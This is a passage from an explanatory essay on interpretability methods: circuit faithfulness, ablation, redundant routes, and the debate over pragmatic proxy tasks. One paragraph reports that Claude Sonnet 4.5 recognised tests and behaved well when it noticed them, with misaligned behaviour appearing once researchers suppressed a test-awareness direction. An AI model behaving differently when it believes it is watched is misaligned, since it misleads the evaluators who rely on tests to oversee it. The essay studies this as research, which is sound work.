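The usual faithfulness scores don't reliably pick out such circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits found by the same method and measured how often the circuit that matched the full model's output probabilities more closely did worse on held-out prompts. With resampled ablation on one group of tasks, this happened for 15.9 and 24.4 percent of pairs from two methods that rank edges by slopes, 20.6 percent from a method that removes edges one at a time, and 13.2 percent from a fourth method, Edge-SP.

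Neither way of finding circuits has a clear advantage in these rates. The choice of ablation made a much larger difference. For one of the slope-based methods, the rate rose from 24.4 to 46.2 percent when the researchers replaced activations with their means, which makes the faithfulness score little better than chance at choosing between two circuits. Each of these pairs already included a better circuit, so a better search wouldn't have solved the problem.

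Comparing performance across prompts also requires allowing for chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes a circuit found on one version of a task and compares its performance on a second version with that of a circuit found on the second version. Two estimates for the same circuit could differ by a median of 5.6 percentage points just because of which test prompts the researchers sampled, so a shortfall smaller than that is poor evidence that a circuit fails to carry over. A circuit found on the first version may also work on the second even though a circuit found on the second doesn't work on the first, as we would expect if the first version requires everything the second does and more.

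Researchers can instead look for a new circuit on the changed inputs and check whether it has the same components. For image models, *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that leaves out components whose place in the circuit is unstable. Its circuits generally overlapped more across sets of images than those found by standard methods, and the overlap improved most where accuracy on the new images also improved most. This suggests that some components found by standard methods reflect the particular images used. On one set of unusual images, however, the overlap varied widely for both methods.

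High overlap can mislead, because two circuits may share components that the network uses for everything. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) therefore defines a robust network as one whose circuits for the same class stay similar when the inputs change and whose circuits for different classes stay distinct. Low overlap can also mislead, since Hu and colleagues cite findings that a network's algorithm can stay fairly constant during training while the components that carry it out change. When that happens, a list of components goes out of date sooner than a description of what they do.

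### Looking for missed routes

Someone who wants to prevent a behaviour needs to know about the routes that could produce it but aren't in use yet. Removing p stops N from answering yes on input 1, because the score falls to −1. But if someone later removes q for another reason, the score rises to 1 and N answers yes again, because a and b are still there.

Listing the paths reveals this problem, but testing p alone does not. Some influence scores would not reveal it either, because the slopes from a and b are zero on input 1. Testing sets of components also works if we think to remove p and q together.

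Hu and colleagues describe a case from neuroscience that shows why parts sometimes need to be tested together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, an area in each half of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Either side could therefore maintain the plan and restore the other, which silencing one side alone could not have established.

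*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes a circuit's faithfulness from its completeness, which is whether it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. A faithful circuit can omit a backup component. A circuit that does well on average can also fail on individual inputs, and earlier studies found that circuits do poorly on inputs chosen to make them fail.

This aim favours the all-paths account in principle, because one component is guaranteed not to affect another only if no path leads from the first to the second. In practice, early components of a language model almost always have such a path, and a pruned graph leaves out many paths that exist. Neither account currently offers a way to certify that a large model has no other route to a behaviour.

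### Choosing components by their usefulness

Perhaps researchers should stop asking which components are responsible and use whichever method works. Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why their team at Google DeepMind moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on specific problems. They recommend choosing a goal that matters for safety, then a proxy task, meaning a measurable task on today's models where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. They try simple methods first and develop complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

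The main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests. It had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8 percent. They learned that the original result was misleading without having a full account of how the model recognises tests.

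Nanda and colleagues also think proxy tasks would have saved them time on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they improved how well autoencoders reconstruct activations without learning much about whether the features were useful. They learned more when they tested the prediction that classifiers built on a few features would generalize better to new kinds of input. The prediction was mostly false.

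Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy doesn't show when that success will carry over to the real goal. They argue that it supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They point out that edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when the prompt is rephrased. They also cite the failure of autoencoder classifiers, but as evidence that the training data hadn't determined which features would generalise.

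The rotated network from earlier illustrates their point. Suppose we want to detect x = 1, and z is 0 in all our test inputs. Checking whether h1 exceeds 0.5 works perfectly, because h1 is 0.8 when x = 1 and 0 when x = 0. Checking whether v exceeds 0.5 works equally well. But when x = 0 and z = 1, h1 is 0.6 and v is 0, so only the first detector gives a false positive. The proxy gives us no reason to prefer v, but analysing what the output depends on does.

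A pragmatist can answer that we should have included inputs with z = 1. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn against optimising too hard for a proxy, and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. They advise researchers to keep testing on different inputs, which would expose the first detector only if someone thought to vary z. Joshi and colleagues state in advance which variation is needed. This is easy in a network with two inputs but much harder in a language model.

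The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks need different amounts of certainty about a network's variables. Steering may only require finding the right subspace, while editing a single fact may require isolating one variable within it. The Sonnet result is enough to show that the original tests were unreliable, but treating 8 percent as the model's rate of misbehaviour when it does not identify the situation as a possible test requires ruling out that the subtraction changed other things too.

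### One question or two

A pluralist holds that the two accounts don't compete, because one describes how a signal reached the output and the other identifies what mattered to a particular result. Several of the cases above fit this view, such as the difference between tracing a fact and editing it. Hu and colleagues give a similar example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops the birds from singing, but destroying it disrupts their singing only temporarily. Whether the birds need the region to sing in the next minute is therefore a different question from whether they need it to sing a month later.

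But sometimes both accounts are meant to answer the same question. One such question is what N's answer on input 1 will be after we remove certain components. We can forecast this from influence scores by subtracting the removed components' contributions from the original score of 1. The table compares forecasts from the slopes at u = 1 and from the slopes averaged between u = 0 and u = 1 with the actual results.

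| Components removed | Forecast from slopes at u = 1 | Forecast from averaged slopes | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, yes | 0.5, no | 1, yes |
| a and b | 1, yes | 0, no | 0, no |
| p | −1, no | −1, no | −1, no |
| q | 3, yes | 3, yes | 3, yes |

Each set of slopes gives one wrong prediction. The slopes at u = 1 fail to show that a and b matter together, and the averaged slopes wrongly imply that a matters alone. We can't defend these errors by saying that the scores measure something else, because all three columns concern the effects of the same removals. The difference-making account is right here because it relies on the removals themselves.

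Gaining that advantage can take a lot of computation. N has only 15 sets of components to remove, but the model that Wang and Veitch studied has 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 possible sets of attention heads. For a model of that size, researchers have to choose which sets to test using a method that takes less computation, and influence scores are an obvious candidate. But if they rely on the slopes at a single input, they will tend to leave out redundant pairs like a and b, which they most need to test together.
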